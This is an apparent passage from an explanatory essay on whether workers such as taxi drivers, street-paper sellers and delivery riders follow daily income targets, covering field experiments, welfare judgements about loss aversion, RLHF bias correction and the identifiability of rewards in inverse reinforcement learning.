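| Better pay expected in the next hour, with the same income so far | Less likely to stop | Less likely to stop |
| A large fare to Queens instead of ordinary trips | More likely to stop | More likely to stop |

Only the first change distinguishes the two drivers. An unusually generous tip is similar to that change because it adds income without changing the driver's location, but drivers who make more effort with passengers may earn better tips. A payment made at random would avoid this problem.

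How the chance of stopping varies with income could also help distinguish a target from expectations about future earnings. Martin (2017), in *When to quit*, uses taxi records from two cities to look for a particular non-linear relationship between a shift's income and the chance that the driver stops. If the driver has a target, the effect of another dollar on that chance should change around a specific income. There is no reason for expected future earnings to change at the same point, unless they depend on that income.

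Changing expected pay, as in the second row, would show how drivers trade future earnings against effort, though it wouldn't reveal a target. Chen, Ding and colleagues used a field experiment at Uber to vary expected market wages across drivers and over time in *Reservation Wages and Workers' Valuation of Job Flexibility*. An economist who estimated effort costs from this kind of variation would no longer have to infer both those costs and λ from the same stopping decisions.

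## Testing with surprise earnings and randomised pay

An economist who raises some drivers' pay by coin toss knows why it rose. In trip records, high pay may fall on Halloween, and a driver who has already earned a lot that day may also be tired or parked in Queens. A coin toss is unrelated to any of this. With enough drivers, those who get the raise and those who don't are equally tired on average and face the same traffic, so any later difference in their hours must come from the extra pay or something that came with it.

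### Pay rises, windfalls and losses

Economists have used three kinds of change to test for income targets: a temporary rise in pay, an unexpected windfall and an unexpected loss. The table shows how each would affect the invented driver with the $240 target and the neoclassical driver from the first section's table, on a day that normally pays $20 an hour.

| Change | Hours of the driver with a $240 target | Hours of the neoclassical driver |
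|---|---|---|
| Pay rises to $25 an hour | 12 → 9.6 | 6 → 7.5 |
| Windfall of $60 | 12 → 9 | 6 → 6 |
| Fine of $60 | 12 → 15 | 6 → 6 |

The neoclassical driver ignores the windfall and the fine because neither changes what he earns for another hour. The loss-averse driver with λ = 3 would respond exactly as a driver who stops at $240 out of habit would, so these experiments can show that a driver has a target, but not whether the target is a mistake.

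The middle column assumes that the target stays at $240. If the target is instead what the driver expected to earn, as Kőszegi and Rabin propose, it rises when he hears about the pay rise the night before, and he works longer. Longer hours after an announced pay rise can therefore be evidence against a fixed target, but hardly against one based on expectations. Zhang and Fu (2026) argue in *How Do Gig Workers Respond to Unanticipated Income Shocks?*, a set of conference slides on Chinese delivery riders, that the two theories differ sharply only when a change in income is a surprise.

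### A bonus for street-paper sellers

In *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers*, Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026) tested a temporary pay rise for sellers of *Situation Sthlm*, a monthly paper in Stockholm. Most of the sellers lack permanent housing. They choose their own hours, buy each copy for 40 kronor and sell it for 80. In autumn 2024, a staff member tossed a coin in front of each of 109 sellers. The 56 who got heads earned an extra 10 kronor, or 25 percent, on every copy of the October issue sold through Swish, the mobile payment system used for about 80 percent of sales. The other 53 received the same bonus on the November issue.

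A seller who wanted to keep his monthly income fixed would have sold 20 percent fewer copies if every sale earned the bonus, or about 17 percent fewer if a fifth of his customers paid cash. Ekman and colleagues estimate that the bonus instead raised sales by 23.25 copies (standard error 9.33), or 21 percent of the control group's average of 110.68.

Most of that increase comes from a statistical adjustment. The sellers with the bonus sold about 115 copies each, only 4 more than the control group. But they had sold less beforehand, averaging 79 copies of the previous issue compared with 93, and 30 percent of them had sold nothing in two issues a year earlier, compared with 13 percent of the control group. Ekman and colleagues therefore adjusted for past sales, which is sensible because sales of the October issue had a correlation of 0.96 with sales of the previous issue. Without the adjustment,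 sales differ so much between sellers that the trial could hardly distinguish a 20 percent rise from a 20 percent fall. The estimate also depends on the choice of controls, and is no longer statistically significant when all the planned controls are included.

Leaving out the largest seller in the sample also halves the estimate to 11.75 copies, with a standard error of 8.05, so the bonus may have had no effect on the other sellers. This is still evidence against a fixed target, which would imply a fall of 20 percent, or around 20 copies. The smaller estimate is about four standard errors above that.

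A shortage of cash probably doesn't explain most of the bonus's effect. Sellers pay for their copies in advance and wait about 45 minutes to collect the money from a Swish sale, so some may have wanted to sell more but couldn't afford the stock. If the bonus had worked by easing that shortage, they should have bought more copies at a time. Instead, they made 2.3 more trips to the office than the 9.9 made without the bonus, and bought about the same number of copies on each trip. Ekman and colleagues couldn't rule out a cash effect among the smallest sellers, who account for few of the copies sold.

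Sellers in the control group knew that their own bonus was coming and might have held back in October. Ekman and colleagues found no sign of this in how many copies these sellers bought or in their sales at the end of the month. But when the control group later got its bonus, the effect was only about a quarter as large as in October. With so few sellers, this difference could be due to chance.

The trial provides little evidence about targets that adjust. In the first week, the estimated effect was an increase of 2.9 copies, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.8 to 11.6, so sellers could have worked less for a few days while their targets adjusted to the higher pay.

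In a survey after the trial, 32 of the 63 sellers who responded said they had an earnings target, but only 7 of those 32 said they would stop if they reached it early. The bonus had a larger estimated effect on sellers with a target (29.6 copies) than on those without one (7.0), although each group had only about 30 people. Most sellers with a target seem to treat it as something to aim for rather than a reason to stop working once they reach it.

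### The taxi regression on the same sellers

Ekman and colleagues also ran the kind of regression that Camerer and colleagues had run on taxi drivers, using a year of daily Swish records from before the trial. Over 10,380 working days, the elasticity of hours with respect to hourly earnings was −1.04 (standard error 0.02). Taken at face value, this means the sellers were near-perfect income targeters.

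Division bias is severe here because the records contain only the times of each day's first and last Swish payments. A seller who stands outside a station from nine until two every day may appear to have worked two hours on one day and four on the next. On days with more than ten sales, when the payment times are a better guide to hours worked, the estimate was −0.74.

When Ekman and colleagues used the weather as an instrument for pay, the estimates were −0.21 and −0.44, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Rain is a poor instrument for people who work outdoors, because it may keep sellers away as well as customers. They also checked whether sellers took time off after a good day. After earning an extra 100 kronor, a seller was 1.2 percentage points more likely to work the next day, though a run of good health or busy days could explain that.

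The same people therefore look like strict target earners in the regression, but did not cut their sales when the experiment raised their pay. The comparison isn't exact, because the regression measures hours in a day and the experiment measures copies sold in a month. A taxi meter records a shift far better than two payment times do, so the regressions on taxi drivers may not be as wrong as this one.

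### Working more days and doing less on each

Ordinary regression also missed most of the response to pay among Uber drivers, although it got the sign right. Angrist, Caldwell and Hall (2021), in *Uber versus Taxi*, studied 1,600 drivers in Boston who had been averaging between 5 and 25 hours a week. Uber normally kept 20 or 25 percent of their fares. Angrist and colleagues offered them a week without this fee, which raised their pay by 25 or 33 percent. A random half of the drivers got the offer first and the rest got it a week later, so each half was a control group for the other.

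About 64 percent accepted, and they drove roughly 35 percent more hours during the week without the fee. The elasticity was about 1.2, compared with 0.21 from an ordinary regression on the same drivers. Some of the extra hours may have replaced work elsewhere, but the results were similar for drivers who were less likely to be switching from Lyft, a rival service.

These are weekly hours, which can rise even if every driver has a strict daily target. Suppose the invented driver works three days a week at $20 an hour, stopping at $240 after 12 hours each day. When pay rises to $25, he works five days a week and reaches $240 after 9.6 hours each day. His week grows from 36 hours to 48, an elasticity of about 1.3. The drivers in the experiment also worked on more days, so the result is strong evidence against a weekly target but weaker evidence against a daily one.

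The street-paper trial has the same limitation, but it offers a rough check. Dividing average sales by average days worked gives 10.4 copies a day without the bonus and 10.1 with it. A strict daily target would have cut this to about 8.3. Because the bonus rewarded Swish sales, some sellers may have taken a Swish payment on days when they would otherwise have taken only cash. That would make the figure with the bonus too low, so it can't explain why we don't see a larger fall.

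Bicycle messengers in Zurich worked more days but did less on each when their commission rose. In *Do Workers Work More if Wages are High?*, Fehr and Goette (2007) raised the commission of one group of messengers by 25 percent for a month, and later did the same for the other group. *Loss Aversion and Labor Supply* (Goette, Huffman and Fehr, 2004) reports the results from an earlier draft. The elasticity of working on a given day was between 0.72 and 0.82, and that of revenue per shift was between −0.23 and −0.29. Angrist and colleagues put the overall elasticity in the published study at between 1.12 and 1.25, which is higher than these figures suggest.

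Both theories can explain the extra shifts, because a messenger with a target also has more reason to come to work when pay is high. Only the lower revenue per shift suggests a target. It fell by about 6 percent, and the messengers still took home 15 to 20 percent more per shift than before. With a strict daily income target, revenue per shift would have fallen by 20 percent.

The messengers may also have been pacing themselves because they were working more shifts. To test this, Fehr and Goette offered them small gambles, such as an even chance of winning 8 francs or losing 5, and classed those who refused as loss-averse. Only the loss-averse messengers put in less effort when pay was higher. Tiredness alone doesn't explain why attitudes to small gambles would predict effort. But the study included only 42 messengers, and an effect significant in one group but not in the other doesn't prove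 that the groups differ.

The Uber experiment suggests that a driver can be loss-averse about paying for a lease without having an income target. After the free week, Angrist and colleagues offered some drivers another week without the fee for an upfront payment, similar to a taxi lease. A driver who normally paid a 25 percent fee would gain from a $110 lease if he took more than $440 in fares. Only 28 percent of the busier drivers offered this lease bought it. Across all the leases, 56 percent of the drivers who didn't buy would have gained, judging by their fares in the week of the offer. Angrist and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion over the cost of the lease. However, some drivers may not have read the messages, since 36 percent of the original 1,600 had not accepted the earlier week without fees, which cost them nothing.

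### A windfall at ten in the morning

Andersen, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an Understanding of Reference-Dependent Labour Supply*, tested both a pay rise and a windfall at an open-air market in Shillong, India. The vendors there set their own hours and said they earned around 10 rupees an hour.

For two days, Andersen and colleagues offered 138 of 250 vendors an extra 10, 30 or 60 rupees for every hour in which they kept a tally of their customers. On the first day, the vendors' hours didn't change detectably (the confidence interval runs from about 1 percent fewer hours to 0.6 percent more). On the second, every extra 10 rupees an hour lengthened the working day by eight or nine minutes. Neither result fits a strict daily target, under which vendors whose pay had doubled would have gone home after half of their usual 8.4 hours.

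Andersen and colleagues suggest that the vendors compared their earnings with a reference point until they got used to the new pay. They found no sign that the vendors doubted they would be paid or needed more notice. The vendors may instead have needed a day's experience to learn how best to respond, which would not require a reference point.

In the other experiment, a Westerner on the research staff paid 20 of 79 betel-nut vendors 500 rupees for a pack that normally cost 17. This was nearly a week's earnings, enough to put any vendor with a fixed daily target past it at once. One or two of the 20 left soon afterwards but came back at around four o'clock. The chance of a vendor quitting in a given hour was normally 9.7 percent, and estimates of the payment's effect on it ranged from −0.04 to 0.02 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12. The researchers calculated that the experiment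 had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect if vendors went home about 27 minutes early.

The vendors might have stayed in the hope of another generous customer. To check this, Andersen and colleagues hired local people, who didn't know which vendors had received the money, to haggle over betel nuts. Vendors who had lost interest in earning more should have settled for lower prices, but there was no significant change, and the prices they asked were if anything slightly higher. The vendors also might not have counted the 500 rupees as part of the day's takings. Andersen and colleagues made the payment through a sale to reduce this risk. They contrast this payment with the lottery wins studied by Dupas, Robinson and Saavedra, which averaged a day's earnings and had no detectable effect on the work of bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya.

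Even if the vendors did count the money towards their targets, those targets may have risen by as much before the vendors thought about going home. If their targets adjusted as fast as Thakral and Tô estimated for taxi drivers, they would have risen to include all but about 50 of the 500 rupees by two in the afternoon, and almost all of them by six, around the time most vendors leave. The vendors would then have had as much reason to keep working as on any other day.

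This explanation also assumes that an hour's work in the morning took a vendor little effort, or that it wasn't worth going home and coming back. Otherwise he would have left at eleven, when he was still about 300 rupees further ahead of his target than usual and another hour's earnings mattered less to him. The assumption is plausible, because the vendors who didn't receive the money only started to leave at around five. Finding no effect from a windfall at ten in the morning is therefore weak evidence against a target that adjusts quickly.

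Giving a windfall at four in the afternoon would be a better test. Andersen and colleagues recommend varying the time of day, but warn that a vendor carrying a week's earnings in cash might go home just to put the money somewhere safe. Paying electronically would avoid this problem.

Goette and colleagues describe delivery records from two San Francisco firms in which bicycle messengers who had earned $50 more than usual in the morning brought in more revenue early in the afternoon and less towards the evening. They explain this by saying that a messenger works harder when a target comes within reach and eases off after passing it. An effect that lasts until evening doesn't fit a target that adjusts to most surprise earnings within four hours. But nobody assigned the extra $50 at random, so a messenger who felt energetic might have earned more in the morning, kept going after lunch and then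 run out of energy, although Goette and colleagues argue that the quiet lunch hour gave the messengers time to recover.

### Cancelled bookings and fines

The clearest evidence that drivers have income targets comes from unexpected losses late enough in a shift to affect when drivers stop. Duong, Chu and Yao (2023), in *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows*, studied drivers in Singapore whose passengers cancelled a booking or failed to turn up. Afterwards, the drivers worked longer and earned more per hour by taking shorter breaks, driving faster and going to busier places. The estimates account for market conditions and the time lost.

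The effect on ending the shift was strongest when the driver's income was close to his average for a shift, and disappeared when his income was much lower or higher. An income target would produce this pattern. The effect may disappear at low incomes for a simpler reason, which is that a driver who has just started work is already very unlikely to go home, so a cancellation can't make him much less likely to. But that doesn't explain why the effect also disappears at high incomes, when many drivers are about to stop.

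Zhang and Fu studied penalties that 917 food-delivery riders in China received after a low rating, a complaint or a cancellation that was the rider's fault. The penalty came after the delivery, so it took money from the rider without changing the time or effort he had spent. It lowered the chance that he would stop work after that order by 1.12 percentage points. That is a fall of roughly a third, since riders stopped after about 3.4 percent of orders (16,112 shifts and 472,045 orders). Among riders who set their own hours, the chance fell by 2.04 points.

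A rider having a bad day might both make mistakes and change his plans for the evening. To account for this, Zhang and Fu used instruments based on how often the customer and the restaurant had complained about riders in the past year. They also moved each rider's penalties to random points in the same shift in the data, and the effect disappeared, as we would expect if riders were responding to the penalties themselves.

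The slides describe the effect on riders who set their own hours as 1.02 "extra hours of work", and give the equivalent number for Singapore as 1.21. But the Chinese number, 1.02, is a ratio. A penalty lowers the chance of stopping by about as much as another hour of work raises it, which doesn't mean that the rider works another hour. For these riders, only penalties from the previous 20 minutes affected the decision to stop, and riders complete an order about every 17 minutes. If a penalty affects one or two decisions, and a rider who carries on works two more hours, the average shift grows by two to five minutes.

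It is also unclear whether the riders were trying to make up the money. Those who set their own hours lost only 3 to 10 yuan per penalty. The number of orders they had already delivered, which determines most of their income, had no clear effect on when they stopped. If a rider keeps working to make up a 10-yuan fine, he should also keep working when a slow hour leaves him 10 yuan short of his usual earnings, unless he expected the slow hour. Perhaps the penalised riders were annoyed and wanted to end on a better delivery, or hoped to repair their ratings. Zhang and Fu found that the platform didn't give penalised riders less valuable orders in the next hour, but the riders may have feared that it would.

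### Whether the results conflict

Many of these results are compatible because they concern different decisions. A driver whose target adjusts within hours could drive more in a week without Uber's fee, stay at work after a windfall at ten in the morning, and take one more passenger after a cancellation in the evening. He would differ from a neoclassical driver only for a short time after each surprise. The experiments with pay rises measured work over whole days, weeks or months, so they would hardly have detected this difference.

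The Zurich messengers' behaviour is harder to explain with a target that adjusts within hours, or even days. They knew about the higher commission and had it for a month, so such a target would have caught up almost at once, yet the loss-averse messengers still did less per shift. A slow-moving target could explain this, but then a vendor who receives a week's earnings at ten in the morning should also go home early, provided he counts the money towards his target.

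Even among studies that find adjustment, estimates of its speed vary. For riders in China who set their own hours, a penalty stops affecting the decision to quit after about 20 minutes, though it reduces rest breaks for up to an hour. In Singapore the effect of a cancellation fades quickly after the first hour, while in New York the effect of extra earnings lasts about four hours. The speed may differ between jobs, but a 20-minute response could also be brief irritation unrelated to a target.

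## Judging whether a target is a mistake or a preference

Even if an experiment showed beyond doubt that the invented driver stops work at $240, someone designing an app to plan his shifts couldn't decide from that result alone whether to talk him out of it.

### The same advice, valued three ways

Suppose a dollar is worth 3 units to the driver below the target and 1 above it, so λ is 3. After h hours, the disutility of working another hour is 20 + 10h/3 in the same units. This is 40 after six hours and 60 after twelve, so a λ of 3 is just enough to stop him at $240 on both days. The total disutility of a shift of h hours is 20h + (5/3)h², which is 180 for six hours, 315 for nine and 480 for twelve.

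The app advises him to work nine hours on each day. His earnings rise from $480 to $540, and his effort over the two days falls from 660 to 630.

If falling short really hurts him as much as his choices suggest, ending the slow day $60 short counts as −180 and ending the good day $120 over counts as +120. Over the two days he loses 60 and gets back 30 in saved effort, so he is worse off by 30.

If the target is an error and every dollar is truly worth 3 to him, the extra $60 is worth 180. The effort he saves is worth another 30, so he is better off by 210.

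But the error could also be in how much he dreads a shortfall. In that case a dollar is always worth 1, and the advice makes him better off by 60 + 30 = 90. The next table compares the three cases, assuming he leases the cab for 12 hours and can't work longer.

| What a dollar is truly worth | Effect of the advice | Best hours on the $20 day | Best hours on the $40 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 below $240 and 1 above | −30 | 12 | 6 |
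| Always 3 | +210 | 12 | 12 |
| Always 1 | +90 | 0 | 6 |

If a dollar is always worth 3, his mistake is going home early on good days. If it is always worth 1, his mistake is going to work at all on slow days. His trip records are the same in all three cases because they depend only on the weights he acts on, not on whether those weights are right.

### What could count as his welfare

Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, put the disagreement into a formula:

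welfare = ordinary utility + π × gain-loss utility

The policymaker sets π to 1 if he thinks the losses are real and to 0 if he thinks they are a bias. Reck and Seibold treat this choice as a moral judgement the policymaker has to make. Ordinary utility describes what a person would choose if no reference point affected him, but they accept that nobody may ever have observed him in that situation. For the driver, it therefore remains open whether a dollar's ordinary worth is 1 or 3.

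They also prove that, under fairly common assumptions, π doesn't affect whether lowering a reference point is good or bad for someone. If the driver lowers his target to $180, he stops after nine hours on the slow day and still works six on the good one. If a dollar is ordinarily worth 1 and the target makes it seem more valuable below $180, he gains 105 whether or not the losses are real, because he no longer has any. If a dollar is ordinarily worth 3 and the target makes it seem less valuable above $180, he loses 135 if it really is less valuable there and 15 if that is a bias. But π can determine whether he gains or loses from the advice to work nine hours.

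Reck and Seibold call the utility that predicts behaviour "decision utility", following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues. Kahneman contrasted it with experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels when it happens. The driver's λ of 3 describes his decisions. He was wrong to dread the shortfall if he went home with $180 and felt fine by supper, but not if he lay awake over it. Somebody would have to ask him in the evening to find out, because his trip records end when he stops driving. But his feelings may not be all that matters to him. He might accept a miserable evening to earn $60 more towards his daughter's school fees.

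The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel judge welfare by choices alone, including inconsistent ones. Roughly, option A is better than option B if the person never chooses B when A is available, however the choice is presented. Suppose a driver works twelve hours one day and six another when he decides trip by trip, but picks nine hours for each day when he plans his week on paper. By this standard, neither schedule is better than the other. An economist can still rank them by leaving out choices he made under a misunderstanding, but she needs evidence of the misunderstanding other than her own opinion of targets.

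*Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) explains how bets could provide some of that evidence. Suppose a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads six times and accepts worse odds to bet on tails. If she values money equally whichever side comes up, she must wrongly believe that tails is "due". An economist who knows this can learn what she likes from choices that would otherwise look odd. If she now asks for blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, she prefers blueberries, because she has chosen them for the side she thinks is more likely.

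The driver could bet on whether other drivers earned more per hour last month by stopping at $240 or by working nine hours a day. The bet should be about other drivers' records because Kőszegi and Rabin warn that bets can mislead when people already stand to gain or lose money from the outcome, or when they bet on their own behaviour to motivate themselves. A driver who bets on the target reveals a false belief. If he bets on nine hours but still goes home at $240, he knows that the target lowers his hourly earnings, and the bet can't show whether he is right to accept that.

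### Money forgone

The target costs the driver $60, or 11 percent of what he could earn, but the size of the loss doesn't show whether he loses the money by mistake or gives it up willingly. Kőszegi and Rabin discuss small investors who buy and sell so often that fees take a large part of their returns. The investors may overrate their ability to pick shares, or they may enjoy trading, and the fees are the same in both cases.

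How much money a driver gives up by having a target also depends on what he would do without one. Dupas and Robinson estimated in *Daily Needs, Income Targets and Labor Supply* that Kenyan bicycle taxi drivers would earn 5 percent more by working the same number of hours every day. In *The Daily Grind*, a later paper from the same project, Dupas, Robinson and Saavedra (2016) calculated that the drivers would earn about 5.2 percent less without targets. The estimates are compatible because the first compares targets with a fixed schedule, while the second compares them with what the drivers would do if they only weighed money against effort, which is to work less. An app that persuaded a driver to drop his target would therefore raise his earnings only if he then kept to a fixed schedule.

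### Whether it fades with experience

If drivers drop their targets as they learn the job, this suggests that the targets were mistakes. Crawford and Meng note that Camerer and colleagues' negative elasticities were strongest among inexperienced drivers. In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain*, Farber examines the question with many more drivers. He counted drivers as new if they appeared in the records between 2010 and 2013 but not in 2009, which gave him 17,076 after he excluded those with a single shift. Their elasticity rose from 0.3 in the second week to about 0.6 after six months and 0.7 from the third year. On night shifts, it rose from about 0.15 in the first week to 0.8.

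This rise could occur even if no driver changed, because drivers who respond badly to pay earn less for their time and may leave the trade. Farber found some sign of this. Drivers who quit within 12 shifts had an elasticity of 0.08 during those shifts, while groups that lasted longer had elasticities between 0.20 and 0.23. But drivers who worked more than 300 shifts started at 0.23, so their later elasticities must reflect changed behaviour. Farber found the same rise among only those drivers who had worked more than 28 shifts.

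What they learned is less clear. Even in their first weeks, new drivers as a group worked longer when pay was higher, so Farber's data don't show drivers giving up a strict target. A beginner may not recognise a good evening until it is nearly over. Average hourly earnings rose from $24.97 in the first week to $31.97 from the third year, partly because fares went up in September 2012. But Farber cites evidence that experienced drivers are better at finding passengers after a trip to an unpromising area. Drivers who can do that have more reason to keep working, whether or not they ever had a target.

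If the invented driver gave up his target after three years, he might have finally worked out how much money it was costing him. He might also have got used to bad days, so that going home with $180 no longer upset him. In that case, the target served him well while shortfalls still upset him. Keeping the target for twenty years wouldn't show that it suits him either. A driver who goes home at $240 on a good day never sees what he would have earned by staying out, so he may not learn from experience what the target costs him.

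### Whether he would endorse it on reflection

The app could show the driver the sum and ask whether he still wants to stop at $240. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, used a similar test in the laboratory. They paid people to report which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. People whose choices broke a rule they had endorsed got a chance to reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the rule, which suggests they saw the original choices as mistakes.

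This test has an advantage over counting lost dollars because it uses the driver's own standard. If he says "I never noticed" and changes his hours, the target was probably a habit. If he says he knows about the $60 but can't stand going home short of his target, he hasn't miscalculated.

His answer may depend on when and how the app asks, though. If it shows him a table of two-day totals, he may focus on those. On a Sunday afternoon, he may agree to nine hours without remembering how a $180 day feels. If he then returns to his target on the first slow Tuesday, either he lacked the willpower to keep to a good plan or the plan left out something he cares about. Asking him again after a month on the new schedule would be more informative, since he would have experienced both ways of working.

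### Judging each day in isolation

The driver's losses come from comparing each day's earnings with a separate target. If he kept the same λ but compared two days' earnings with a target of $480, following the advice to work nine hours each day would put him $60 over the target and save him 30 in effort. He would then be better off by 90 instead of worse off by 30.

He could do better still by working 2.4 hours on the slow day and 10.8 on the good one. He would earn the same $480 in 13.2 hours instead of 18 and still meet the two-day target. But he would have to know in advance what both days will pay. If the slow day comes first, he has to go home with $48 and trust that the next day will be better.

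Blow and Crawford defended such targets only for a driver who judges each day on its own. But Crawford and Meng point out that the value of a day's income depends partly on how the driver later uses the money he doesn't spend that day. If he is saving for the rent, a dollar from Tuesday and a dollar from Wednesday pay for the same thing, and it is hard to see why Tuesday's total should matter.

This is the strongest reason to call the target a mistake, but it assumes that the driver cares only about what the money buys. If he feels like a failure after a bad day, telling him that the rent is due monthly may not help, because the feeling is about that day. A daily target can also be useful, because a driver who lets himself make up today's shortfall tomorrow may put it off again when tomorrow comes.

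Dupas and colleagues suggest that some income targets cover more than one day. They found that doubling a Kenyan driver's reported need for cash was associated with 11 percent more income over a day but 29 percent more over a week.

### Self-control and daily cash needs

To find out where targets come from, Dupas and colleagues asked 259 Kenyan drivers to keep daily logs in 2009. Each man recorded every passenger he carried, whether he needed money for something in particular that day, and how much he needed. The men reported a need on 90 percent of days, most often for food or bicycle repairs. The average need was about 200 shillings, while average earnings on a working day were 145. Once a man had earned enough to meet the day's need, his chance of stopping work after a given passenger rose by 3 percentage points. The average chance was 9 percent.

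The lottery prizes that Dupas and colleagues gave the men had no detectable effect on when they stopped work, although the prizes should have let them go home sooner if they had simply needed the cash. Even on lottery days, the men became more likely to stop once their earnings reached the day's need. They earned enough to meet their needs on only 41 percent of days. The published version, *The daily grind*, concludes that the needs "are not binding subsistence requirements". The needs seem to have been targets for earned money, which the men based on their expenses.

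Dupas and colleagues propose that such a target works like a painkiller, making cycling less of a strain until the driver reaches it. Suppose this is true of the invented taxi driver. Every dollar is worth 1 point to him, but each hour of work is only a third as much of a strain until he reaches $240. He would make exactly the same choices as before. On the nine-hour plan, his strain would be 55 points lower on the slow day but 135 points higher on the good day, because he would work the last three hours without the painkiller. He would earn $60 more, but his total strain would rise by 80 points, leaving him 20 points worse off.

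That calculation assumes the relief is real. If he is just as worn out and only notices afterwards, the nine-hour plan makes him better off by 90, as in the last row of the first table. Dupas and colleagues say that the welfare effect of targets depends on whether the targets change what workers experience or merely mislead them.

The earlier paper by Dupas and Robinson was more critical of targets. It described them as a personal rule that stops workers from quitting too early in a hard job, but with "substantial welfare costs". Drivers lost earnings, and those whose hours varied more also had worse health. That could be because irregular hours are bad for them, or because sick drivers work irregular hours. The two papers study the same workers but disagree about whether targets help them, mainly because each paper compares targets with a different alternative.

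Even clear evidence of a struggle with self-control can leave it unclear whether to help someone keep to a plan. Kőszegi and Rabin give the example of a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetics and then asks for them during labour. She may have been unable to imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the right one. Or she may still think her plan was best but be unable to carry it out, in which case somebody should help her keep to it. Similarly, the driver might plan at breakfast to stay out until he has $240, but then want to go home after nine hours. Holding him to his plan would help him if he is giving in to temptation and hurt him if he underestimated how tired he would be.

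### The objection of paternalism

All these criteria let an outsider overrule the driver's choices. Critics object that economists who look for mistakes will end up imposing their own values. An economist who thinks in hourly rates may see no point in caring whether a day brings in $180, and may call a driver irrational for caring.

Kőszegi and Rabin reply that they infer people's goals from their behaviour and, in most of their examples, rule out no option in advance. They add that the traditional approach needs untestable assumptions too. Someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might, in theory, prefer to have death imposed on her without a choice. No choice she makes could disprove this, but economists rightly assume it is false. They concede that such assumptions may contain value judgements, but say the same is true of the standard method.

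This reply works well for the coin, because almost everyone who bets on a side wants the money, but less well for the driver who knows that his target costs him $60. He has no false belief to correct, so an economist who calls the target a mistake has to rely on a claim about which of the driver's feelings should count.

Other critics hold that welfare economics should look only for arrangements that people would agree to. If the driver would reject the nine-hour plan whenever someone proposed it, a hidden preference for that plan would be irrelevant to them. Kőszegi and Rabin answer that some policymakers want to serve people's values even when people don't choose according to them, and so need a way to find out what those values are.

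A milder approach is to help people who make a particular mistake without restricting anyone else. The app could suggest nine hours, which the driver could ignore. A driver with no target would lose almost nothing, and one who had never done the calculation might gain $60. But Kőszegi and Rabin warn that policies which are harmless to rational people may hurt people who are irrational in some other way. A driver who relies on his target to keep him from going home at noon might accept the suggestion, lose the habit of working to a target, and then fail to work the nine hours.

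Another way to limit the role of the policymaker's opinion is to use Reck and Seibold's formula to check whether the recommendation changes with π. They try this on retirement in Germany, where many people stop work at exactly the official "normal" age. In a simple model of loss aversion, raising that age improves welfare whether π is 0 or 1. Larger pensions for those who retire later are a good idea mainly if π is 0. Taken literally, the first result means that the government should raise the age as far as it can, but they discuss several reasons not to. In the abstract of the published version, Reck and Seibold (2026) claim a benefit only for "local increases".

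AI developers also have to make this judgement when they correct human feedback for bias. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a language model estimates how likely each human judgement is to reflect a bias, and the training method gives suspect judgements less weight by lowering β. The paper assumes that biases obscure people's true preferences, and it cites people's greater sensitivity to losses as an example of how their judgements go wrong. The experiments use questions designed to have a better and a worse answer, such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. The question of whether a driver should mind going home with $180 has no better or worse answer. If the language model labelled his choices on slow days as biased, the system would give them less weight, although they may be the best evidence of how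 much a shortfall hurts him.

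## What behaviour alone can reveal about rewards

A system that learns from trip records has only the driver's driving to go on, whereas an economist can ask him to place bets or reconsider his choices. Even if the system had unlimited records showing exactly what he would do in every situation, many different rewards could lead a perfectly rational driver to make the same choices. The records also wouldn't show what he expects, how impatient he is or how rational he is.

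### Rewards that fit a rational driver

Research on IRL began with the easiest case, in which the observer knows that the person always takes the best action. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result. A policy π is optimal for the rewards R if and only if, for every action a,

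(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward for each state. P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving between states when the person follows the policy, and P_a is the same table for when he takes action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, the weight on a reward that comes one step later. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward he can expect from each state if he follows the policy. The condition therefore means he could never gain by taking a different action once and then going back to the policy.

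Each state and action adds one inequality, and infinitely many reward functions usually satisfy them all. The inequalities used earlier to calculate the driver's loss aversion are a simple example:

40u₊ ≤ v′(6) ≤ v′(12) ≤ 20u₋

They imply that λ is at least 2 but set no upper limit. They also hold if u₊, u₋ and v′ are all zero, in which case the driver cares about neither money nor effort. Amin and Singh point out that no experiment can exclude this empty reward, because someone who cares about nothing may act in any way.

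Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state, never changes the best policy. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states describe the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. For the taxi driver, "every state" has to include being at home, because an extra $5 for each trip, with nothing extra for resting, would keep him out longer.

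A less obvious change also leaves behaviour the same. Rawat and Rust give the formula, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999 as potential-based reward shaping:

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × [average of h(s′)] − h(s)

Here h can assign any number to each state, and the average is over the states s′ that action a might lead to. The person receives a bonus for entering a state and loses it on leaving, so his choices don't change.

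After 11 hours of the slow day, the invented driver has taken $220, and his lease allows one more hour. That hour would earn him $20, but he would pay about $54 to avoid the effort. With λ at 3, his reward function subtracts an extra $2 for every dollar he is short of $240 when he goes home. We assume no discounting and set h to −40 at $220 and to 0 at $240 and at home.

| Choice | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
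|---|---|---|
| Drive the last hour | −34 | +6 |
| Go home with $220 | −40 | 0 |
| Go home with $240 | 0 | 0 |

Driving scores 6 more than going home in both columns, so a rational driver makes the same choice in both cases. A Boltzmann-rational driver would also stop equally often in both. But the first driver dreads going home short, while the second gets extra satisfaction from each dollar up to $240 and doesn't mind what total he stops at.

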